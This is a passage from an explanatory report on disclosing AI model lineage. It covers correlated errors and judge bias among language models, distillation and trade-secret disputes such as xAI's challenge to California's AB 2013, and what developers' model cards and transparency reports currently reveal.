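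*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used models as judges to grade other models on public leaderboards. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it couldn't recognize correct answers to questions it got wrong.

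Goel and colleagues asked 39 models 8,707 questions, each with and without answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's CAPA similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. The scores each judge gave correlated with the models' similarity to that judge, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the judges.

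Much of that reflects ability, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, the weakest for Llama 3.3 70B. In one case, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. These results suggest that leaving the judge itself out of a ranking isn't enough to make the ranking fair. They don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

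Judges can also favor related models on questions with no single right answer, where error overlap can't reveal the bias. In *Preference Leakage*, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two student models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other. A bias score of 20% would mean, for example, that each judge picked its own student 60% of the time while the other judge picked that student 40%.

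For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% with one student model, as mentioned earlier, and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were −0.1% and 1.7%. A builder who saw the teacher named on the student's card would therefore know which judges to suspect, but not how biased they are. The bias also grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, so a card would be more useful if it gave that share as well as the teacher's name.

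Knowing about overlap could also help people who use one model to label training data for another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two models were initially less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy.

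### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Shared errors can also harm people outside the company that chose the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated firms that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When the firms used language models picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom the firms were right to reject.

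A second simulation limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, and its results were mixed. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants had more offers to choose from. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest model from each developer. Those models overlapped more than randomly selected ones, but they were also more accurate.

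Better cards would do little for the rejected applicants. Applicants don't choose the models, and a firm that reads a card doesn't learn which models other employers use. A regulator looking for this kind of harm would need a record of which firms use which models, as well as the overlap between those models.

### Builders can measure overlap themselves

A builder who can test the models on its own customers' questions needs a developer's overlap figures less, because those figures would come from different questions. Such tests can be small and inexpensive. Teng and colleagues' method kept its advantage with only a few hundred labeled questions, and Chen ran the core experiments on 15 models for about $47. The insurance company's main expense would be paying experts to write the correct answers.

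A few hundred questions may be enough to choose a team but not to estimate how often it will fail. In one of Chen's tests, all 15 models were wrong on six of 200 questions, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 6.4%. At a million claims a year, the company couldn't tell whether to expect 11,000 shared failures or 64,000.

A builder may not know which model it has tested. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) recorded the names of the models requested from developers' services, but not the versions that produced the responses. A builder could run its tests in March and be using a different model under the same name by June.

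A company that combines models can run its own tests, which is a good reason not to rely on the overlap scores on a model card. This is a weaker argument against disclosing lineage, because lineage is hard to discover by testing and knowing it would help the company decide what to test.

### Tracing flaws, licenses and withdrawn datasets

Lineage is also useful to builders who run only one model. When someone finds a fault in a model, the people using its descendants need to know. The original developer often can't tell them, because anyone can download open weights and build on them without asking. If each new model's card names its parents, a program can trace those links in reverse to list a model's descendants. Laufer and colleagues drew a family tree from one IBM Granite model, and a fault in that model would mean checking 146 others.

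Such a list shows only which models might have the fault, because a descendant may never have picked it up or may have lost it in later training. Builders would still have to test their own models, but they could test for one specific fault.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it, or the models fine-tuned from those. If a dataset's owner took it offline after finding private medical records in it, a builder who saw the dataset listed on the card of their model's ancestor would know to test whether their model can reproduce the records. The card would need to give the dataset's version as well as its name, because an earlier or later version might not contain the records.

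A model's license terms can also apply to models derived from it, even several generations later. Chae and colleagues note that far more things could count as derived from an open-weight model than from ordinary software, including fine-tuned models, the model's outputs, and other models distilled from those outputs. If the insurance company doesn't know its fallback model's teacher, it can't look up the teacher's terms.

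With a lineage record, the company's lawyers would know which developers' terms to read, but that wouldn't settle what the company may do. It is still uncertain whether copyright covers model weights, and a parent's card may not mention every rule its developer has announced. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the Qwen cards don't refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined.

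### Would anyone read it?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that rules requiring businesses to inform people usually don't work. Most people don't read loan documents or privacy policies, and those who do often don't understand them. Each new disclosure also leaves people with less attention for the others. If a model card had several more pages about the model's ancestors, those pages could easily go unread or be misunderstood too.

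There is some evidence that users care little about what model cards say on safety and governance. Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how much a card says about these topics and how often people download the model. If users cared, one might expect models with fuller cards to be more popular. But downloads include those by hobbyists and automated systems, and the study counted keywords instead of measuring whether the information was useful.

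The usual reply is that system builders are expert readers. A company choosing three models may have engineers, a budget and weeks to decide, while someone signing a mortgage has an hour and no training. Builders also don't have to read every card themselves. If lineage is in a fixed, machine-readable format, a program can warn them that two models share an ancestor.

This reply works better for lineage than for overlap scores. Learning that two models share an ancestor prompts an engineer to test them, whereas a low overlap score looks like a recommendation to combine them. An engineer who followed it without checking accuracy could end up choosing GPT-4.1-nano. Kim advises builders to measure each model's ability first and to compare overlap only between models of similar ability. Publishers of overlap scores could make this easier by including both models' accuracy on the same questions.

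## Why developers withhold this information

Developers may have commercial and legal reasons to leave lineage off a model card, even if they accept that system builders would use it. Most of these reasons are about naming teacher models and datasets. They apply less to behavioral overlap, because anyone who can query two models can measure how often they make the same mistakes.

### Trade secrets

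Developers run expensive experiments to find out which teachers and datasets produce a good model, and a rival could copy the result from one line of a model card. If Developer C trained 20 trial models before choosing a mix of teachers, a rival that read the mix on C's card would have to train only one.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument in court. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers wrote that developers spend heavily to find data their rivals don't use, and that the law would hand those rivals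 a "roadmap". They added that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about its data. That may be true of consumers, but a company that combines models can use lineage to decide which pairs to test.

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has value because others don't know it. Publishing a secret ends its protection, but only for the facts the owner publishes. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new way of filtering data, which could say that it filters its data without revealing the method.

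The same reasoning applies to teacher models. A developer could disclose that it trained a model on another company's outputs without revealing which model it used, what questions it asked or how it filtered the answers. If it also named the teacher, rivals would learn which model to use, but the questions and the filtering would stay secret.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the California law while xAI's case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had not said its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so a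 developer with a more specific claim might do better.

xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI's own conduct suggests that broad categories give little away. The day after it sued, it published a summary of its training data and said that the summary revealed no trade secrets. Popular AI describes the summaries from both OpenAI and xAI as lists of broad groups, such as public internet data and data from users.

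CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming as its own secret the personal data and copyrighted work it got from other people. This is a fair complaint about ownership, but it doesn't fully answer the commercial argument, because a list can be valuable even if every item on it is public. Choosing the items is the expensive part. For example, only Developer C knows whether it chose GPT-4o as a teacher, even though anyone can use that model.

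Even if a teacher's name is a trade secret, the law might still require a developer to disclose it. The US Constitution bars the government from taking property without compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Hattingh explains that courts often weigh the economic harm to the company, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. He doubts that AI developers had strong grounds for that expectation, because the industry is so new. Companies that invest under settled secrecy rules would have a better claim, so disclosure may become harder to require the longer lawmakers wait.

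Developers can't rely on the courts to undo the harm from a leak either. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed another xAI suit, which accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). If xAI published such information in a model card, it would have no case against a rival that read it there.

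Secrecy is most reasonable for an in-house teacher that the developer hasn't released. Rivals could learn from its name that a stronger model exists, and they could use the student's release date to estimate when the developer finished the teacher. The fixed label suggested earlier, such as "internal teacher 7", would hide the name. A random label would be better, because rivals might infer from the number 7 that the developer has six other internal teachers.

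### Terms of use and the distillation dispute

Some developers restrict customers from training competing models on their models' answers. OpenAI's terms do this with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents. If Developer A's terms had such a rule, Developer C would be admitting to a breach of contract if it accurately wrote "fine-tuned on a million answers from A's model" on its model card.

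A written admission matters because A might struggle to win without one. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, points out that copyright protects the work of human authors. Under traditional doctrine, a developer that trains on a model's answers therefore doesn't infringe copyright in them. A would have to rely mainly on its contract and would need evidence that C trained on the answers, which C's card would provide.

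In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation itself "legitimate and useful", but object that the companies used proxies to get around regional restrictions and broke the American developers' terms.

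Parts of the advisory resemble lineage entries written by an accuser. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o. They also list 12 teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. That list can't be right for the original R1, released in early 2025, because GPT-5 and several of the other teachers came out later. The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek said its base model may have learned from OpenAI's answers on ordinary web pages. The two accounts could both be true of different versions or different stages of training, and a lineage entry for each version would have made that easier to check.

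China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also write that the advisory gave no evidence. The Foreign Ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). At talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

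The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The agencies already accept that distillation is a standard technique, so China's defense of it doesn't address the charge that the companies broke their contracts. Even if the companies did break them, the terms could still be unfair.

Some Chinese researchers have openly named the American models whose outputs they used for training. AsiaOne describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These descriptions contain most of what a lineage entry needs, but they come from research papers published before the September advisory. A company's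 lawyers might be less willing to approve the same disclosure on a product's model card now.

### Should developers be free to distill?

Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, thinks American developers should be free to distill leading models. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes his two main reasons. He considers it overreach for AI companies to control what customers do with the answers they pay for, and he notes that those companies didn't ask permission before training on other people's work. He also fears a future in which one company controls the best AI. He does not defend distillation with stolen credentials.

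Karim supports the same view with an analogy. A student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later builds a condensed course hasn't stolen the professor's brain. The analogy is weaker if the student agreed, as a condition of entry, not to teach a competing course, which is closer to the terms of use.

The argument against unrestricted distillation is mostly about who pays for the original research. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused. The teacher's developer is paid once for an answer that improves a competitor's model for as long as people use it. If distillation were unrestricted, companies would have less reason to fund new teachers. Tan accepts part of this argument, since he wants the leading models to remain more expensive than open-weight ones. The Shanghai researchers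 themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

If developers had permission to distill a model, they would lose much of their legal reason for hiding that they used it as a teacher. Developer A could even let customers train on its model's answers on condition that they name the model on their model cards. Naming it would then be evidence that Developer C had kept its contract.

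Hidden distillation may also create a new problem for system builders. The three agencies advised American developers to "subtly alter" their models' responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A student trained on altered responses might learn errors that the teacher's ordinary customers never see. A builder who didn't know about the teacher would have no reason to look for these errors, and they wouldn't show up as shared errors even if the builder compared the student with the ordinary version of the teacher.

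### Why a blank field is hard to interpret

The developers with the most to disclose have the most reason to say nothing. Suppose 30 of 100 models learned from teachers whose terms forbade it, and all 30 cards leave the teacher field blank. Whether a blank is suspicious depends on what the other 70 developers do:

| Other developers who leave the field blank | Total blanks | Share of blanks that hide a forbidden teacher |
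|---|---|---|
| 70 of 70 | 100 | 30% |
| 35 of 70 | 65 | 46% |
| 5 of 70 | 35 | 86% |

A blank field for teacher models would become more informative as more developers filled theirs in. As long as blanks are common, a buyer should read one as "unknown", not "no teacher". A developer could also falsely write "none", and only an outside test or a leak would expose that.

Legal risk also gives developers a reason not to publish overlap scores. An unusually close match with a competitor's model would invite questions about its cause, even if the two developers had simply trained on similar data.

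### Copyright claims over training data

Copyright owners are less likely to sue over a dataset they don't know about, so a developer has a reason not to list its data even if it believes it used the data lawfully. Claims can be very expensive. In July 2026, a court approved a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic.

The law is also unsettled. After a judge ruled that Meta's use of copyrighted work to train its AI was fair, 13 bestselling authors asked him for permission to appeal. They argued that courts had already answered the same question differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Until the courts agree, a developer can't know whether listing a source would be harmless or expensive.

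Advocates of disclosure can reply that the liability comes from copying the work, and that the law has no reason to help a developer hide unlawful copying. This is a good answer for developers who broke the law, but a weaker one for those who didn't, because defending a lawful use in court also costs money.

A summary by category is of limited use to copyright owners. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of her drawings. The California summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

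Copyright is a much stronger objection to disclosing data overlap than to disclosing lineage. Developer C could name A's model as a teacher without listing any books. It could also name a public dataset such as FineWeb-Edu at little added risk, because copyright owners can already inspect the contents, though naming it would confirm that C had used them.

### A base model's country of origin

Developers may also worry that buyers will reject a model because of where its base model came from. An American company that fine-tunes a Qwen model could lose a government or banking customer once the model card names Alibaba, even if the company's own tests find nothing wrong. The September advisory gave such customers another reason to be wary.

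The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. Chen and Li, writing in Global Times, cite figures from OpenRouter, an industry tracker, that put weekly use of Chinese models ahead of American ones for 19 weeks in a row. They also report that nearly 200 US startups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Global Times has an obvious interest in presenting Chinese models as popular, but ABC News also describes them as gaining ground in the US. These reports show that many developers are willing to use Chinese models, but not that they are willing to say so on a model card. The startups' appeal suggests that some developers feel political pressure.

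Some buyers have good reasons to ask about a model's origin, such as a contract that excludes certain suppliers, and a developer that hides the base model prevents them from choosing on that basis. But origin is a poor guide to behavior. The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 showed almost none of R1's censorship, so a buyer who rejected them for censorship would have been mistaken. A developer worried about stigma could publish its own test results next to the base model's name.

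### Security and cost

Knowing which models are related could help attackers who find a weakness in one model exploit it in another. Defenders could use the same information to find the models they need to fix.

Documentation burdens small developers most. A large company can assign staff to the work, but someone who fine-tunes models at home has to do it alone. According to Popular AI, the California law makes no general exception for small developers or open-weight models, and it counts fine-tuning that materially changes a model as a substantial update. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model may know nothing about the data used to pretrain it.

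Disclosing only lineage would take much less work. Small developers usually have little to report, often one base model and one or two datasets, and can refer readers to the base model's card for the rest. Companies that use many teacher models, rating models and outside data providers would have more work to do, but they are better able to do it.

Overlap scores are harder for a small developer to provide, because each new model adds another comparison. The developer could avoid most of that work by running its model once on a common test and publishing the model's answer to each question, so that others can make the comparisons.

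### Alternatives to naming everything in public

Developers don't have to choose between publishing every name and publishing nothing. Developer C, whose fallback model learned from the answers of the insurance company's drafting model, could disclose its teacher or data in several ways:

| Form of disclosure | What Developer C would disclose | What the insurance company would learn |
|---|---|---|
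| Names | A's model, on the public card | The fallback and drafting models are related |
| Categories | "Another company's model", on the public card | The fallback model had a teacher, but not which one |
| Confidential, to customers | A's model, under a signed agreement | The two models are related, if the company signs |
| Confidential, to a regulator | A's model, in a private filing | Nothing, unless the regulator acts on it |
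| A statistic | How much of a public dataset its training data contains | Something about data overlap, but nothing about the teacher |

Giving a category such as "another company's model" instead of a name protects secrets well. But the company most needs to know whether the same name appears on two cards, and that category could refer to a different company on each card.

A trusted third party could hold the names of the teacher models and say only whether two models share a teacher. Even those answers could reveal a teacher's name. Suppose another model's card lists GPT-4o as its only teacher. If the third party confirmed that this model and Developer C's model shared a teacher, anyone who saw the answer would know that C had used GPT-4o. The third party would therefore have to limit who could ask and how often.

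**Confidential disclosure** fits trade-secret law better, because companies normally protect a secret by sharing it only under a confidentiality agreement. Hattingh suggests that controlled disclosure, for example to regulators, might meet part of the public's need. A regulator could use such filings to check whether many employers rely on closely related models, but the filings wouldn't help the insurance company choose its three models. A confidentiality agreement with the developer would help the company, though a large insurer could negotiate one more easily than a startup could. Neither arrangement would give researchers or the public the information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting California's law, argues that people need this kind of information as citizens as well as consumers.

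Confidentiality also doesn't solve the problem of teacher models that a developer was forbidden to train on. If Developer A sued Developer C, a court could order C to hand over what it had told its customers.

**Legal protection for honest entries** would address that problem. A narrow version would stop A from using C's card as evidence, but A could still sue using its own records of C's requests. A would know from the card whose account to examine, so C might still prefer to leave the field blank. A broader version would also exclude any evidence that A found because of the card. That would make disclosure much safer for C, but it would let a developer break its contract and then protect itself by admitting it. Lawmakers could limit the protection to models released before a certain date, so that developers could correct old cards without gaining permission for future breaches. A US law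 would not prevent a lawsuit in another country.

### Reporting a statistic in place of the data

A developer can also publish a number calculated from its training data and keep the data private. The closest precedent is train-test overlap, which is how much of a test's data appears in a model's training data. A model can score well on a test with high overlap by memorizing the answers. GPT-4, for example, solved all ten programming problems in a set from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones.

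*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024. Only nine had provided enough information about the overlap between their training data and the test data. Four had released their training data. The other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer, kept it private but published an analysis of the overlap or of how they had filtered it out. So at least some companies will publish a statistic about data they won't release.

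The researchers also obtained new information from three developers by contacting them directly. They had less success with a shared protocol, under which every developer would use the same tests, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but few others joined, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

Without a shared protocol, the numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI matched characters in its GPT-4 analysis, while other developers matched tokens. These methods miss translations and paraphrases, and they count stock phrases that many documents contain. Zhang and colleagues add that developers may not have good records of everything they used at each stage of training. Missing records would also leave gaps in lineage entries, even if developers were promised confidentiality.

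One of the nine models was Palmyra X V3, whose wrong answers on Helm were almost identical to those of Google's text-unicorn. Palmyra's developer, Writer, had published its analysis and code for train-test overlap, but that analysis compared training data with tests, so it couldn't reveal a match with another company's model.

Data overlap between two models is harder to measure than train-test overlap because both training sets may be private, while many test sets are public. To get around this, developers could each compare their training data with the same public dataset. If Developers A and C each reported that their training data contained 60% of its documents, they would have between 20% and 60% of that dataset in common. If each reported 90%, the range would be 80% to 90%. The figures would not cover documents outside the dataset, and both developers would have to use the same version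 of it and the same rule for counting a match. Developers have not yet agreed on such standards for train-test overlap.

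## What developers disclose now

Developers publish a lot about their models, but many don't name the other models they used in training. IBM and a few others name some of the models used to produce their training data. The main audit of large developers doesn't cover whether models make the same mistakes.

### Thirteen companies and 100 questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores large developers on what they make public. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 disclosure items, each worth one point. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled disagreements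 by discussion. The average score was about 41. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

Two of the items are directly relevant to lineage. One, called "model dependencies", covers which models the developer derived its model from and how, for example by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. The other covers the five largest sources of synthetic data.

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the group of four items that includes model dependencies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They could have earned the model dependencies point by stating that their model wasn't derived from any other, so they hadn't clearly said even that. Amazon, Google and OpenAI wrote their own reports, so the researchers probably didn't overlook a statement on those companies' websites.

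That leaves at most seven companies with the point for model dependencies: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. IBM definitely earned it. IBM and DeepSeek earned a separate point for naming their sources of synthetic data. Midjourney and Mistral didn't, since they scored zero on all 34 items about data, computing power and training methods.

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of those 34 points. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic one of these points for listing the ways it acquired data for Claude 4, including "data we generated internally at Anthropic". A reader can't tell from that phrase whether a model wrote the data or which model did.

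The average score in the previous edition was 58, but disclosure didn't necessarily get that much worse. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They do report some clear reversals. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

The scores also depend on how much effort each company put in. After seeing their first scores, companies corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 items, and their final scores were about 10 points higher. A system builder may therefore learn more by asking a developer directly than by reading the published documents.

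Ten of the companies contacted didn't take part, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Apple, which declined. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although one company told the researchers that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for such developers. Business customers may expect more documentation than consumers do, though Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, scored zero for model dependencies.

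Finding this information can be hard even when it is public. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent built on Claude 4 search for information about the six companies that hadn't written reports. Overall, the agent missed less than people did. But on data, computing power and methods, it missed up to eight items per company that people had found, and it found at most one that they had missed. The researchers think this is because such details are usually deep inside long technical documents. Newer agents may do better, but a fixed lineage field would make the search unnecessary.

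### IBM's two answers about Granite

IBM's answers about its Granite 3.3 model come close to a usable lineage entry. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names five models that generated synthetic training data: two versions of Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and two Granite models for writing code. IBM says it used the data to teach Granite skills such as reasoning, following instructions and using tools.

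If another model's card named the same version of Mixtral as a teacher, a system builder could see that the two models had a common parent.

But when asked about model dependencies, IBM answered, "The model is not dependent on or derived from any other model." It said it had trained Granite from scratch. The index team gave IBM one point for this answer and another for naming the five models.

IBM's two answers are consistent if "derived" refers only to weights. But the index's definition includes distillation, and training on another model's outputs can be a form of distillation. Someone who read only the answer about dependencies would conclude that Granite has no parent models, although IBM trained it on the outputs of at least five models. Separate questions about weights, outputs and ratings would have avoided the confusion.

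IBM's list may not be complete either, because the index covers only the five largest sources. The experiment with censored answers about Taiwan showed that even a small source can have a large effect.

The item on synthetic data also doesn't cover which models rated or selected the training data. IBM says it built Granite partly from web pages filtered with its GneissWeb method, which used a Mixtral model to score documents for quality. Mixtral therefore seems to have influenced which web pages Granite learned from, in addition to generating some of its later training examples.

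It is also unclear which version of Granite the list describes. The index team scored Granite 3.3, but IBM gave computing figures for Granite 3.0, speed measurements for Granite 3.1, and model sizes that included some Granite 4 models. The five models may have generated data for the whole series or only part of it.

### What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic name

DeepSeek didn't write a report for the index, so the researchers reconstructed R1's lineage from a scientific paper and its supplement. Stanford CRFM credits DeepSeek with explaining how its own models, including V3, helped generate R1's training data. DeepSeek names only its own models as deliberate sources, which carries little legal risk. IBM also took little risk, since the outside models it named have permissive licenses. Neither case shows that a developer would disclose using a teacher model whose terms forbid it.

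Alibaba discloses more in some documents than in others. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the technical report for Qwen 3, in which Alibaba's researchers write that they used an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, to expand the pretraining data. But in the overview of its *Training data disclosure statement* (2026), written for customers, Alibaba Cloud refers only to "synthetic data generated by our proprietary professional models" and doesn't name the models.

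The customer statement covers all Qwen models together, along with another Alibaba series called Wan, so it is hard to compare with the Alibaba research mentioned earlier, which named GPT-4 and GPT-4o as sources. The statement mentions only synthetic data from Alibaba's own models. That may be accurate for the newest Qwen models and incomplete for older ones, but readers can't check without a separate entry for each model.

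Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated July 23, describes the data behind Claude Opus 5. Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" next to "Model dependencies", which probably means Opus 5 didn't start from an earlier model's weights. But Anthropic also reports using synthetic data, so Opus 5 must have learned something from other models.

The form asks which models on the market generated that data. Anthropic listed speech-to-text, language and vision-language models but didn't name any specific ones. It also said that some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that aren't on the market.

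Anthropic also says, in its entry on user data, that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal versions of its models. That data could include answers from the internal versions, which would make them possible ancestors of the new model. A reader looking for teacher models would therefore need to check this entry as well as the one on synthetic data.

In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, gave this summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness (AIAL, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Among other problems, AIAL noted that Anthropic didn't list the models that generated synthetic data. The summary is still an improvement, since AIAL couldn't find one for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025 (AIAL, *Claude Opus 4.1*).

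If the insurance company used Opus 5 and another developer's model together, it couldn't learn from the Opus 5 summary whether the other model had helped train Opus 5.

### Later releases can come with less information

A developer that discloses something about one model may not disclose it about the next. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's items to 41 releases from 17 model families. GPT-5.6 drafted the scores, and both researchers then checked all of them against the documents. The second researcher could see the first one's decisions, so the two checks weren't independent.

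Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases, each pair from the same family. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. The decreases totaled 38 points and the increases 28. DeepSeek's first three releases in the study each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three, ending with V4-Flash, scored 5, 4 and 3.

These totals are mainly about data and computing power, because only one of the 24 items concerns earlier models. The study also covered only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether developers named the teachers they used afterward. The table below compares the item on earlier models with some of the others:

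| What the developer disclosed | Open weights only (27 releases) | Open data and code too (14 releases) | All 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Amount of training data | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Models it derived the release from, or that there were none | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Mix of subjects in the data | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Overlap between the data and every reported test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

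Developers were more than twice as likely to report the amount of data as to say whether the model was derived from another. Some of the 24 releases without credit for lineage probably have no parent models, since a developer that trained a model from scratch without saying so would also score zero. A blank field on a model card is ambiguous in the same way, and developers could resolve this with one sentence saying whether the model has a parent.

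Even Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models, lost the point for model dependencies with OLMo 3 after earning it with OLMo 2. Its total score stayed at 17 because OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three.

Islam and Zaman counted earlier documents only if the developer stated that they still applied, so a lost point doesn't mean that Ai2 withdrew a document or hid a parent model. They recommend that developers state in each release which earlier descriptions still hold and which have changed. That would save developers from repeating themselves and readers from guessing.

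Meta's disclosures about Llama's training data have become less specific over time. For Llama 1, Meta listed seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl and 15% from C4. For Llama 2, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave percentages for four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge. The Llama 1 list isn't detailed enough to calculate the exact overlap with another model's data, but it shows which public datasets to compare.

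A developer can score zero in the last row of the table even if it discloses some train-test overlap. To earn the point in the index, it must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes. Zhang and colleagues had credited nine developers, including Meta, with useful information about train-test overlap. Meta scored zero in the index because it reported the overlap for the main tests of Llama 3.1 but not for all of the tests.

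### Cards on Hugging Face

Nearly all popular models on Hugging Face have a card. Chae and colleagues found one for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of 1.86 million models in 2025, and half of those cards had about 238 words or fewer.

Chae and colleagues also checked the 500 models' documentation and found an explicit license for 85% of the models and an acceptable use policy for 21%. They propose a new card template to address the hidden heritage problem. They counted safety terms, use policies and licenses, but didn't count how many of the 500 cards name a teacher. That number can't be inferred from the 29% of models with usable parent links, because those links cover only weights.

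A card may also link to a paper or another document that contains information the card lacks. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how much difference such links make for 26 models that write code. A language model scored the documentation on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including privacy, licensing and working conditions. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone and 2.82 for the cards together with the documents they referred to.

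Following the links also changed the apparent trend. Among large changes between releases, the cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements. With the linked documents included, there were 7 declines and 16 improvements. Islam and Zaman relied mainly on technical reports and also checked other official documents, so their finding is less likely to be skewed by omitting linked documents.

Xu and colleagues didn't score lineage, but their results suggest that system builders should read the linked papers before deciding that a developer has disclosed nothing. Builders should also check which version each paper describes, because some links in the study led to documents about a different model or release. Relying on such a document could lead builders to attribute the wrong parent to their model.

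### Shared mistakes are missing altogether

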